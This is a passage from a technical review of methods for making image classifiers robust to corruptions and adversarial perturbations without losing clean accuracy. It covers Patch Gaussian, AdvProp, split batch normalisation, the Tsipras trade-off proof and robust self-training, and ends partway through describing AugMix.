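*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports a test that varied the share of clean images in adversarial training. The training program picks a perturbation size for each image at random, and raising a setting $M$ makes a size of zero (a clean image) more likely. On CIFAR-10, raising $M$ from 1 to 2 improved the clean accuracy of both a ResNet-18 and a much larger WideResNet, as the weighted loss predicts, but made only the WideResNet less robust to the strongest attack. The ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 92.08% to 92.77%, and its accuracy under that attack rose from 43.45% to 44.85%. The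 WideResNet's clean accuracy rose from 94.19% to 94.56%, while its accuracy under the attack fell from 48.27% to 46.63%.

### Noise confined to a patch

Lopes and colleagues looked for a way to mix clean and altered content within a single image. They started from two simple augmentations, Cutout and Gaussian noise. Cutout replaces a random square of the image with a uniform colour, which tends to raise clean accuracy but does little for robustness. Adding Gaussian noise to the whole image tends to improve robustness but not clean accuracy.

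Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise only inside a randomly placed square. If the square is very large, the noise covers the whole image. If the noise is very strong, it destroys everything inside the square, which approximates Cutout. Settings in between leave part of the image intact and make the rest noisy.

The table shows the ImageNet results after 90 passes through the data. The mCE was computed on the released, compressed files, and the last column leaves out the three noise types. For full-image noise, the number is the largest standard deviation used, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

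| Network and augmentation | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | mCE without noise types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.4 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, Cutout | 76.2 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| ResNet-50, Gaussian noise up to 0.1 | 75.6 | 73.9 | 75.4 |
| ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian | 76.0 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| ResNet-200, ordinary | 78.6 | 67.5 | 68.6 |
| ResNet-200, Cutout | 78.6 | 67.1 | 68.7 |
| ResNet-200, Gaussian noise up to 0.1 | 78.7 | 65.8 | 67.8 |
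| ResNet-200, Gaussian noise up to 0.2 | 78.1 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| ResNet-200, Patch Gaussian | 78.7 | 60.4 | 63.4 |

With this method, ResNet-200's mCE fell by 7.1 and its clean accuracy stayed level, consistent with the study's title, which claims better robustness "without sacrificing accuracy". ResNet-50, however, lost 0.4 points of clean accuracy. Chance could explain much of that loss, but the table doesn't support a claim of no loss. The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title. It claims gains in both robustness and clean accuracy only for models that are "large relative to the dataset size", such as ResNet-200 on ImageNet and every network tested on CIFAR-10.

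The ResNet-50 result is also affected by the minimum clean accuracy that Lopes and colleagues set when choosing models, which was 76.0% for ResNet-50 and 78.5% for ResNet-200. They measured robustness as accuracy on noisy images minus clean accuracy. Like relative mCE, this measure improves when clean accuracy falls, so it favours models close to the minimum. The chosen ResNet-50 model has a clean accuracy of exactly 76.0%.

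If no model reached the minimum, they reported the one with the highest clean accuracy. The Gaussian noise result for ResNet-50, 75.6%, is below the 76.0% minimum, so apparently every noise strength they tried on that network lowered clean accuracy by at least 0.8 points.

On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian raised a WideResNet's clean accuracy from 96.2% to 96.6%, while full-image noise lowered it to 94.1%. In object detection, where a network has to locate objects as well as name them, the standard accuracy score on clean images also rose with Patch Gaussian, from 33.2 to 34.2, and fell with full-image noise, to 29.3. On noisy images, both methods scored 26.1, compared with 11.6 for ordinary training.

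### What patches do to the use of fine detail

Lopes and colleagues also added single waves to images, as Yin and colleagues had done, and measured both the change in the first layer's output and the errors in the final predictions.

Training on full-image noise made the first layer respond weakly to high frequencies, which protects the predictions against noise but discards detail that later layers could use. With Cutout, the first layer passed on more fine detail, and the predictions remained sensitive to high-frequency disturbances. Patch Gaussian also let the first layer pass on fine detail, but it made the predictions fairly insensitive to these disturbances. On images that contained only high frequencies, the Patch Gaussian network was about as accurate as the ordinary one, while the network trained on full-image noise did much worse.

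These results connect the two explanations for the loss of clean accuracy. A network trained on images with intact detail beside noisy patches can benefit from keeping its fine-detail filters and learning when to ignore them. This probably takes more capacity than ignoring fine detail altogether, which would fit the better result on ResNet-200, though the frequency maps don't test that. Lopes and colleagues used stronger settings for Cutout and full-image noise in the maps than in the accuracy table, to make the differences easier to see.

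The corruption scores are consistent with the maps. On fog, full-image noise raised the ResNet-50's corruption error from 58.9 to 59.7, while Patch Gaussian lowered it to 56.6. On low contrast, full-image noise raised the error from 74.8 to 75.4, while Patch Gaussian lowered it to 71.4.

### A retest on three datasets

*Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* tested both kinds of noise again in 2025. Every network was a WideResNet-28-4 trained for 300 epochs, and each result is the average of five runs. Accuracies are in per cent, and the corrupted images include four corruption types beyond the usual 15.

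| Dataset | Clean: ordinary | Clean: patch noise | Clean: full noise | Corrupted: ordinary | Corrupted: patch noise | Corrupted: full noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 73.0 | 81.4 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.9 | 73.7 | 68.9 | 45.5 | 55.3 | 57.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 58.8 | 58.3 | 57.7 | 22.3 | 23.2 | 23.9 |

Patch noise again gave most of the robustness of full-image noise with a much smaller loss of clean accuracy. The gain on CIFAR-10 is clearly larger than the variation between runs, but the change on CIFAR-100 is not. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy probably fell slightly, with little gain in robustness.

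With the same network and training recipe, training with full-image noise lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 points on CIFAR-100. Both datasets have 50,000 training images, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. Whether a network is "large relative to the dataset" therefore depends on how hard the classes are to tell apart as well as on the number of images. When the networks also trained with TrivialAugment, which applies one random standard alteration to each image, the drop from full-image noise shrank to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 points on CIFAR-100.

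### How strong the alterations are

Modas and colleagues tested strength directly by multiplying all of PRIME's strength settings by a factor $\alpha$. They trained a ResNet-18 for 30 passes at each value of $\alpha$, using 100 values between 0.001 and 100 on CIFAR-10 and 20 values between 0.01 and 100 on ImageNet-100. They left out the consistency term to save time.

As the alterations grew stronger from almost nothing, corruption accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell. Corruption accuracy peaked near $\alpha = 0.2$ on CIFAR-10 and near $\alpha = 1$ on ImageNet-100. Beyond the peak, both accuracies declined slightly, so the trade-off exists only up to that strength.

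PRIME's standard strength is $\alpha = 1$, about five times the best value for CIFAR-10. The 0.8 points of clean accuracy it loses on that dataset in the main comparison of methods may therefore be partly avoidable. But that comparison used longer training and the extra consistency term, which could change the best value of $\alpha$.

The best strength for the altered images also depends on the size of the network. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) used their method, AdvProp, to train eight EfficientNets, a family of networks from the small B0 to the large B7, on equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images. A weak attack could change each pixel by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, and a strong attack by at most 4. B0 had a clean accuracy of 77.3% without adversarial images, 77.6% with the weak attack and 77.1% with the strong one. B7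 rose from 84.5% without adversarial images to 85.0% with the weak attack and 85.2% with the strong one. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong adversarial images.

### Batch normalisation and mixed batches

Some of the clean cost may come from the way networks normalise their internal signals. In batch normalisation, each channel of a layer rescales its values $z$ using the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the current batch:

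$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta .$$

The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During testing, the network uses averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ collected during training.

Suppose a share $w$ of the batch is altered, and the clean and altered images have means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_a$ and variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_a^2$ in some channel. The batch as a whole then has

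$$\mu = (1-w)\mu_c + w\mu_a, \qquad \sigma^2 = (1-w)\sigma_c^2 + w\sigma_a^2 + w(1-w)(\mu_c-\mu_a)^2 .$$

If the inputs to a batch-normalisation layer have mean 0 for clean images and mean 2 for altered ones, both with variance 1, a batch with equal numbers of each has mean 1 and variance 2. After normalisation, and before the learned scale and shift, the clean values have mean −0.71 and standard deviation 0.71, instead of the 0 and 1 they would have if normalised separately. The altered values have mean 0.71 and the same standard deviation, so the shared statistics fit neither group. This may not reduce accuracy, because the later layers train on the same distorted values and can adapt to them, but experiments are needed to find out.

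AdvProp gives the network two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and an auxiliary one for adversarial images, and shares all other weights between the two kinds of image. After training, the network classifies every image with the clean set. Xie and colleagues compared AdvProp with training on the same mix of images using one set of normalisation layers for both kinds. The table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent.

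| Network | Ordinary training | Mixed images, shared normalisation | Mixed images, separate normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 77.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3 | 77.9 | 80.1 |

Using separate batch-normalization layers for clean and adversarial images eliminated the loss of clean accuracy and produced a small gain at every network depth. It also improved robustness to corruptions. AdvProp lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) of EfficientNet-B0 from 70.7 to 66.2 and that of B7 from 59.4 to 52.9. With shared layers, B7's mCE fell only to 56.0.

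### Separate layers for ordinary augmentations

AdvProp's altered images are adversarial, so its success might not carry over to noise or colour changes. *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?* (Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk, 2020) tested the same idea with ordinary augmentations. Each batch went through the network twice, once with strong alterations and the auxiliary layers and once with the main layers, and the two losses counted equally. At test time, the network used only the main layers.

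On CIFAR-10, sending completely unaltered images through the main layers made clean accuracy 1.6 points lower than with RandAugment alone, probably because the network overfitted to images that never changed. Mirroring the images removed the loss, and Cutout produced a gain of 0.5 points over RandAugment alone. All the figures are averages of ten runs with a small WideResNet.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) |
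| --- | --- |
| RandAugment | 95.8 |
| Two RandAugment batches, separate normalisation | 95.8 |
| RandAugment and Cutout batches, shared normalisation | 96.1 |
| The same, with separate means and variances | 96.1 |
| The same, with separate scales and shifts as well | 96.3 |

Adding mildly altered images, with no change to the network, produced more than half of the gain. Separating only the means and variances added nothing, and the remaining 0.2 points required separate learned scales and shifts too. This is evidence against mismatched statistics being the main problem, at least for RandAugment. Separate scales and shifts give the network a little extra capacity to treat the two kinds of image differently, so the result fits the weighted-loss explanation better.

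With Gaussian noise as the strong alteration, the method raised clean accuracy from 93.2% to 95.2%, slightly above the 94.9% of a network trained with Cutout alone. Noise no longer lowered clean accuracy, but the method added both Cutout images and separate layers, so this comparison doesn't show which of them was responsible.

The separate layers also made the small WideResNet less robust to corruptions. Its average error on CIFAR-10-C was 15.9% with RandAugment alone and 19.1% with the two-branch method, because the main layers had seen only mild alterations. But on ImageNet, a ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose from 77.6% to 77.9%, and its mCE fell from 70.8 to 69.2. Merchant and colleagues could improve both accuracy and robustness further by averaging the predictions from the two sets of layers, but this requires running every test image through the network twice.

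### Which experiments isolate network size

The four ResNets tested by Xie and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of capacity, since they share a design and differ mainly in depth. With shared normalisation, the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training images fell from 3.2 points with 50 layers to 1.4 with 200, although not steadily. Among the EfficientNets, with shared normalisation and the stronger attack, B0 lost about 1.1 points and B7 gained 0.6. But these networks also differ in width and input image size, so depth or the number of weights can't explain the whole difference.

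For ordinary noise, the best evidence is in the two rows of the Patch Gaussian study with noise up to 0.1. With the same noise and 90 passes, clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points for ResNet-50 and rose by 0.1 for ResNet-200. If single runs vary by about 0.1 points, as in the *ResNet strikes back* experiment, the 0.9-point difference is too large to be due to the random seed. The two Patch Gaussian rows are less informative about the effect of network size, because Lopes and colleagues chose the patch size and the minimum accuracy separately for each network.

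The paper's CIFAR-10 results don't show the same benefit. Training with full-image noise lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points for the WideResNet and 2.2 for a Shake-Shake network, even though the paper describes the Shake-Shake network as higher-capacity and it was trained for three times as long. The two networks have different designs, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

A larger network has more capacity to fit altered images, but it also overfits more easily and so gains more from any augmentation. Either effect would reduce the loss of clean accuracy, so even a well-controlled test of network size would not distinguish them. Accuracy on the clean training images could help. If a small network lacks capacity, robustness training should lower its accuracy on both those images and the test images. If a larger network benefits from less overfitting, its accuracy on the training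 images should fall while its test accuracy rises.

When Xie and colleagues passed clean test images through the auxiliary layers, B0 lost 3.4 points of accuracy and the larger B7 lost 1.9. They interpret the smaller gap as a sign that large networks represent clean and adversarial images more similarly.

### Training length

PRIME's 0.9-point gain in clean accuracy on ImageNet may come partly from extra training. According to Modas's thesis, PRIME's 100 training passes started from PyTorch's pretrained ResNet-50 instead of from scratch.

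AdvProp needs roughly seven times the usual computation for each pass through the data. Its strong attack takes five steps per image, each requiring about as much computation as a normal training step, and the network then trains on both the clean and the adversarial version. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) tested AdvProp with an ordinary amount of total computation, which allowed only 15 passes. Accuracy dropped to 66.8%, far below that of the full-length version. But this also cut the network's training on clean images to 15 passes, which would lower accuracy even without adversarial images.

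The order of clean and adversarial images also affects clean accuracy. When Xie and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B3 only on adversarial images, its clean accuracy was 78.2%, against 81.7% for ordinary training. When they used adversarial images for the first 175 passes and clean images for the rest, the loss shrank from 3.5 points to 0.2. The larger B7 ended 0.3 points above ordinary training. Training on clean images afterwards can thus recover most of the lost accuracy, though Xie and colleagues suspect that it also overwrites some of what the network learned from the adversarial images.

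## When theory says a loss must occur

A small network or a short training run can lose clean accuracy that a larger network or a longer run would keep. Some loss can remain even with unlimited capacity and data, and the best-known proof of this is for adversarial perturbations. For common corruptions, whether any loss must remain depends on whether a corrupted image of one class can look the same as a clean image of another.

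### The best possible classifier for a mixture

Suppose a share $q$ of all images is corrupted, and a classifier has to label each image $z$ without knowing whether it is one of them. Let $p_{\text{clean}}(z,y)$ be the probability that a clean image is $z$ and has label $y$, and let $p_{\text{corr}}(z,y)$ be the same probability for a corrupted image. The most accurate classifier possible chooses

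$$\hat y(z)=\arg\max_y\ \big[(1-q)\,p_{\text{clean}}(z,y)+q\,p_{\text{corr}}(z,y)\big].$$

Statisticians call this the Bayes classifier. It uses the true probabilities, so neither limited data nor limited capacity affects it.

If corruption preserves labels, and no clean image can also be a corrupted image of another class, the second term only adds weight to the correct class. The classifier then labels every clean image as it would if corruption did not exist, so it loses no clean accuracy.

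Clean accuracy can fall when a corrupted image of one class looks the same as a clean image of another. Suppose that two species of fish differ only in that one has stripes, that 70% of 1,000 photographs show the striped species, and that half of the photographs are blurred. Blur erases the stripes, so a blurred striped fish looks exactly like a sharp plain one.

| | Striped species | Plain species |
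| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp photographs | 350, stripes visible | 150, no stripes visible |
| Blurred photographs | 350, no stripes visible | 150, no stripes visible |

A classifier that answers "plain" whenever it finds no stripes is right on all 500 sharp photographs and 150 of the blurred ones, or 650 in total. But 350 of the 650 photographs without visible stripes show the striped species, so the best classifier answers "striped" every time and is right on 700. This lowers clean accuracy from 100% to 70% and raises accuracy on blurred photographs from 30% to 70%. If less than 43% of the photographs were blurred, "plain" would remain the better answer when no stripes are visible, and the best classifier would lose no clean accuracy.

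Real blur also softens the fish's outline and the background. A classifier that can detect this can answer "plain" for sharp photographs without stripes and "striped" for blurred ones. It then classifies 850 photographs correctly, including all the sharp ones. So a corruption can destroy the information that separates two classes without lowering clean accuracy, as long as the classifier can detect the damage.

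Most ImageNet-C corruptions are easy to see, and the mildest leave most of the detail intact, so this kind of overlap is probably rare. It could still occur if slight blur removes the faint markings that are the only difference between two dog breeds.

### A distribution in which robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a two-class problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust to attack. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each example has $d+1$ features:

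$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases},\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1).$$

With $p=0.95$, the feature $x_1$ matches the label 95% of the time, and a small change cannot reverse its sign. Each of the other features is almost useless alone, because its mean $\eta y$ is tiny compared with its standard deviation of 1. Their average is much more informative, because it has the same mean but a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt d$. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

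Now let an attacker change every feature by up to $2\eta=0.06$. This is enough to move the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so that the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The average is then right only 0.13% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has an accuracy under this attack of at most

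$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

For $p=0.95$ the bound is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy is right on at most 19% of attacked examples.

The factor of 19 comes from the reliable feature, $x_1$, which is wrong in 5% of clean examples. A classifier can get these examples right only by following the weak features. The attacker reverses the weak features in the other 95%, which makes them indistinguishable from the 5% but with the opposite labels. The classifier therefore gets these attacked examples right only as often as it gets the clean 5% wrong. Since there are $95/5=19$ times as many of them, each clean error allows at most 19 correct answers under attack.

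A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by about five points. More data cannot remove this loss, because the attack makes examples of one class identical to clean examples of the other. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that an adversarial trade-off also persists with unlimited data in a different model, where each class follows a bell curve.

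### From attacks to random corruptions

The proof does not apply to random noise of the same size. If each weak feature moves up or down by 0.06 at random, the changes almost cancel in the average, which still gives the right class 99.86% of the time. The attack succeeds because all 10,000 changes point towards the wrong class, whereas sensor noise is unrelated to the label.

A milder form of the trade-off carries over to corruptions that erase the weak features. Suppose a corruption replaces them with random values of mean zero in half of the examples and leaves no other trace. The best classifier for clean examples alone is right on 99.9% of them but only 67% of corrupted ones, because it often follows weak features that no longer contain information. The best classifier for the mixture goes against $x_1$ only when the weak features strongly disagree with it. It is right on 98.5% of clean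 examples and 94% of corrupted ones, so it loses 1.4 points of clean accuracy. If it could detect the corruption, it would be right on 99.9% of clean examples and 95% of corrupted ones.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) compares random and worst-case perturbations for two classes with bell-shaped distributions. An example counts as an error if more than a share $\rho$ of its possible perturbations would be misclassified. For any fixed $\rho$ above zero and up to one half, the lowest achievable error exceeds the Bayes classifier's clean error by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. When $\rho=0$, so that a single misclassified perturbation counts as an error, the excess does not shrink. In many dimensions a random perturbation rarely points towards the other class, but an attacker can always choose one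 that does.

This excess can occur without any loss of clean accuracy. Going by the paper's formulas, when the two classes are equally common, the Bayes classifier is also the best classifier against attacks, so the excess consists entirely of errors on perturbed examples.

Robey and colleagues trained networks mainly on the most harmful of many random perturbations of each image. The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 93.8%, and accuracy on randomly perturbed images rose from 91.3% to 93.8%. A standard form of adversarial training reached 84.4% on clean images and 84.2% on perturbed ones. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, Robey's method raised clean accuracy from 94.4% to 95.0%. These perturbations are far weaker than the noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 that worked best for Rusak and colleagues,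 so the results provide little evidence about severe corruption.

### How far apart real classes are

The loss in the Tsipras example occurs only if the attacker can turn one class into another. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this is possible in real image datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. It defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, and looked for the closest pair of images with different labels.

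| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual limit on an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

Yang and colleagues found that the classes in every dataset they studied are more than twice as far apart as the usual attack can move an image, after they left out a few duplicate or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

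They then proved that such separation allows a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If different classes are at least $2r$ apart, the classifier can assign each input to the class containing the nearest possible image. An attack that moves an image by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the answer stays correct. The Tsipras distribution does not satisfy this condition, because its bell curves overlap and $x_1$ is sometimes wrong.

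The proof assumes knowledge of every image that could belong to each class, which no training set provides. Yang and colleagues also measured distances only within particular datasets, and closer pairs could exist outside them. They acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution.

Their experiments suggest that poor generalisation causes most of the loss in practice. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean test accuracy from 93.8% to 83.5%, but clean training accuracy stayed at 99.8%, so limited capacity is an unlikely cause. On Restricted ImageNet, training accuracy fell by 1.5 points and test accuracy by 3.1, so limited capacity could explain part of that loss.

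Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to improve generalisation, recovered some of the lost accuracy. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 91.7% to 93.1%. But it also raised the ordinary network's clean accuracy from 95.9% to 96.7%, so most of the gap remained.

Another theoretical result limits how far the best classifier against attacks can depart from the Bayes classifier. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, studied two-class problems in which the classifier can take any form and the probabilities of the two classes cross cleanly at the boundary between them. They proved that defending against attacks of size up to $\varepsilon$ moves the boundary by at most a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$, or a constant times $\varepsilon$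 if the boundary is smooth. The resulting loss of clean accuracy depends on how many images lie in the strip between the two boundaries.

The theorem's finite-data version needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of input values $d$. If $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the number needed is about $\varepsilon^{-2d}$, which is within the range given, two input values require 10,000 examples and the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image require $10^{6144}$. A practical training method may need far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

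### Class separation and random noise

In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) applied the separation argument to random noise. They let noise change each pixel value by at most 0.106, which is half the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes. Noise within this limit cannot make images from two classes in the dataset coincide, so any loss it causes should be avoidable in principle.

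The table shows their results for a large WideResNet, averaged over 20 runs. The random changes are uniform, meaning every value up to the limit is equally likely.

| Largest change in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with noise up to 0.106 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 91.7 | 59.3 |
| 0.02 | 91.9 | 67.5 |
| 0.05 | 90.4 | 83.8 |
| 0.07 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| 0.106 | 86.1 | 88.2 |
| 0.15 | 82.0 | 84.2 |

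Training at the separation limit lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points. Since the classes do not overlap at this noise level, at least in the dataset, the likely cause is the training and not the task itself. Weak noise may have raised clean accuracy slightly, but Siedel and colleagues caution that the gain is not statistically significant. They did find a significant gain on a simple dataset with two inputs, where noise training reduced a random forest's clean error from 0.47% to 0.22%. (A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.)

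The separation distance was a poor guide to how much noise to use in training. The noise limit that gave the best clean accuracy was less than a fifth of the separation limit on CIFAR-10 and nearly twice the separation limit on the simple dataset. Siedel and colleagues propose a robustness score, the relative change in accuracy when noise is added, that has the same weakness as relative mCE. The score ranks the network trained with noise up to 0.15 highest, although the network trained with noise up to 0.07 is more accurate on both clean and noisy images.

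The largest change in any pixel is also a poor measure of distance for blur, fog or contrast. These corruptions can change pixel values by far more than 0.1 without making a dog look like a cat, so the separation argument doesn't show whether a loss must occur. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) proposes a distance that gives more weight to changes in the direction of another class. Under the ideal version of this distance, the true labels are robust by construction, and robustness no longer conflicts with accuracy.

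### How correct extra data can raise the error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that clean accuracy can fall even when a perfectly accurate and robust solution exists and the model can represent it. In their analysis, the loss comes from having too little training data.

Their argument uses a linear model. A small version has three inputs, the output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3$, and true weights $(4,0,1)$. The only training example has inputs $(0,0,1)$ and correct output 1, so $w_3$ must be 1, but $w_1$ and $w_2$ can take any value. Training finds the weights that fit this example with the smallest sum of squares, which are $(0,0,1)$.

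We now add an altered copy of the example, with inputs $(1,1,-3)$. Its correct output is $4+0-3=1$, so the alteration preserves the label. Since $w_3=1$, fitting the copy requires $w_1+w_2=4$. The true weights $(4,0,1)$ satisfy this equation, but the smallest weights that do so are $(2,2,1)$, which split the 4 equally between the first two weights when all of it belongs to the first.

The effect on the error depends on how much each input varies among the test examples. If the squared errors in the three weights count 1, 10 and 1 times, the test error is

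$$E(w)=(w_1-4)^2+10\,w_2^2+(w_3-1)^2 .$$

Adding the copy raises the error from $16+0+0=16$ to $4+40+0=44$. It reduces the error in the first weight but introduces one in the second, where errors count ten times as much.

If all three errors counted equally, the copy would have reduced the total from 16 to 8. It increases the weighted error in this example only if the second weight's error counts more than three times as much as the first's. Adding another correct equation, $w_1-w_2=4$, would set all the weights to their true values and reduce the error to zero. The loss therefore comes from too little data combined with a preference for small weights that does not suit the task.

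Neural networks can also fit their training data in many ways, so something similar may happen to them. Raghunathan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training shrinks as the number of labelled images grows. Tsipras and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite, finding that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. Both patterns could occur if the loss first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Min and colleagues (2020) in which this happens for weak attacks, with the loss eventually shrinking to zero.

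### Robust self-training

Unlabelled images can supply some of the missing information. Robust self-training, which researchers introduced in 2019 to improve resistance to attacks, has two steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled images, and use it to label a large set of unlabelled ones.
2. Train a new model on both sets, so that it matches the labels and also gives stable answers when the images are altered.

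In the linear example, unlabelled data show how much each input varies, and therefore that errors in $w_2$ count ten times as much as errors in $w_1$. Robust self-training keeps the constraints $w_3=1$ and $w_1+w_2=4$. Among the weights that satisfy them, it picks those whose predictions on the unlabelled data are closest to the ordinary model's. This means minimising $w_1^2+10w_2^2$, which gives weights of about $(3.64,\,0.36,\,1)$. Their error is 1.45, compared with 16 for the ordinary fit and 44 for the fit with the altered copy.

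Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited unlabelled data, the method never increases clean error in linear problems without label noise. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions for clean and attacked images.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
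| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | No | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial training | No | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | Yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | No | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7 | 63.1 |

Robust self-training cut the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training from 7.9 points to 3.4. The loss is 4.6 points when compared with ordinary self-training, which had the same unlabelled images. The method therefore only reduces the loss for neural networks, whereas it removes the loss in the linear theory.

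Training for robustness to rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts did not reduce clean accuracy. With a smaller network, training on random rotations and shifts raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.1%, and robust self-training raised it further to 95.8%. Accuracy under the worst combination of rotation and shift rose from 0.2% to 67.7% with random rotations and shifts, and to 70.9% with robust self-training. Some of the last gain in clean accuracy may come simply from the extra images used in self-training.

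The method also depends on the ordinary model labelling the new images well. *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* (2024) reports that clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by around 30% and adversarial robustness by around 20% when the share of wrong labels rose from 30% to around 50%.

### Which losses are unavoidable for corruptions

A loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable for every classifier only when classes overlap. In the Tsipras example, an attacker creates the overlap. A common corruption can also create it, but a loss is then unavoidable only if the classifier cannot detect the corruption and corrupted images are common enough to change the best answer. Losses caused by limited capacity or too little data can shrink with a larger network, more images or a better training method.

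The random-noise experiments by Robey et al. and Siedel et al. come closest to testing these theories on corruptions, but both groups used small images and only one kind of corruption. Random rotations are another average-case test, though ImageNet-C does not include them. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes a version of robust self-training that uses random noise, but it measures guaranteed resistance to attacks, not accuracy on corrupted images.

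A different form of self-training has worked well on ImageNet-C. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) used 300 million unlabelled images and trained each new network with strong augmentation and other random disturbances. The resulting model reached 88.4% clean accuracy and reduced mCE from 45.7 to 28.3. The method combines extra data, augmentation and larger networks, so its success does not show that a shortage of data caused the earlier trade-off.

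AugMix and PRIME can raise both clean and corrupted accuracy, but this does not prove that the unavoidable part of the loss is zero. The theory concerns the best possible classifiers, while experiments compare imperfect networks, where better generalisation could hide a small unavoidable loss. One test would be to give a network an extra input, during both training and testing, that indicates whether each image is corrupted. If overlap were the cause, this information should restore the lost clean accuracy. AdvProp's separate normalisation layers do something similar for adversarial images and removed the loss, but they also add a little capacity to the network.

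## Training and test-time methods that keep clean accuracy

Patch Gaussian, separate normalization layers and robust self-training all reduce the loss of clean accuracy, while early freezing usually doesn't. Of the other methods, described below, some change the training images or the network, some combine two networks, and one adjusts a trained network to the images it receives in use.

### AugMix

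Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, alter each training image $x$ in three steps:

1. Make three copies and apply a separate chain of one to three random operations to each, such as rotating, shearing or reducing the number of colour levels.
2. Average the three results with random weights $w_i$ that add up to 1.
3. Blend this average with the original image in a random proportion $m$.

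The result is

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x).$$

A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable. Blending several short chains with the original image gives variety while keeping the result close to the original, which makes up half of the blend on average.

The program creates two such blends per image, and the network predicts class probabilities for all three versions: $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. Training then minimises

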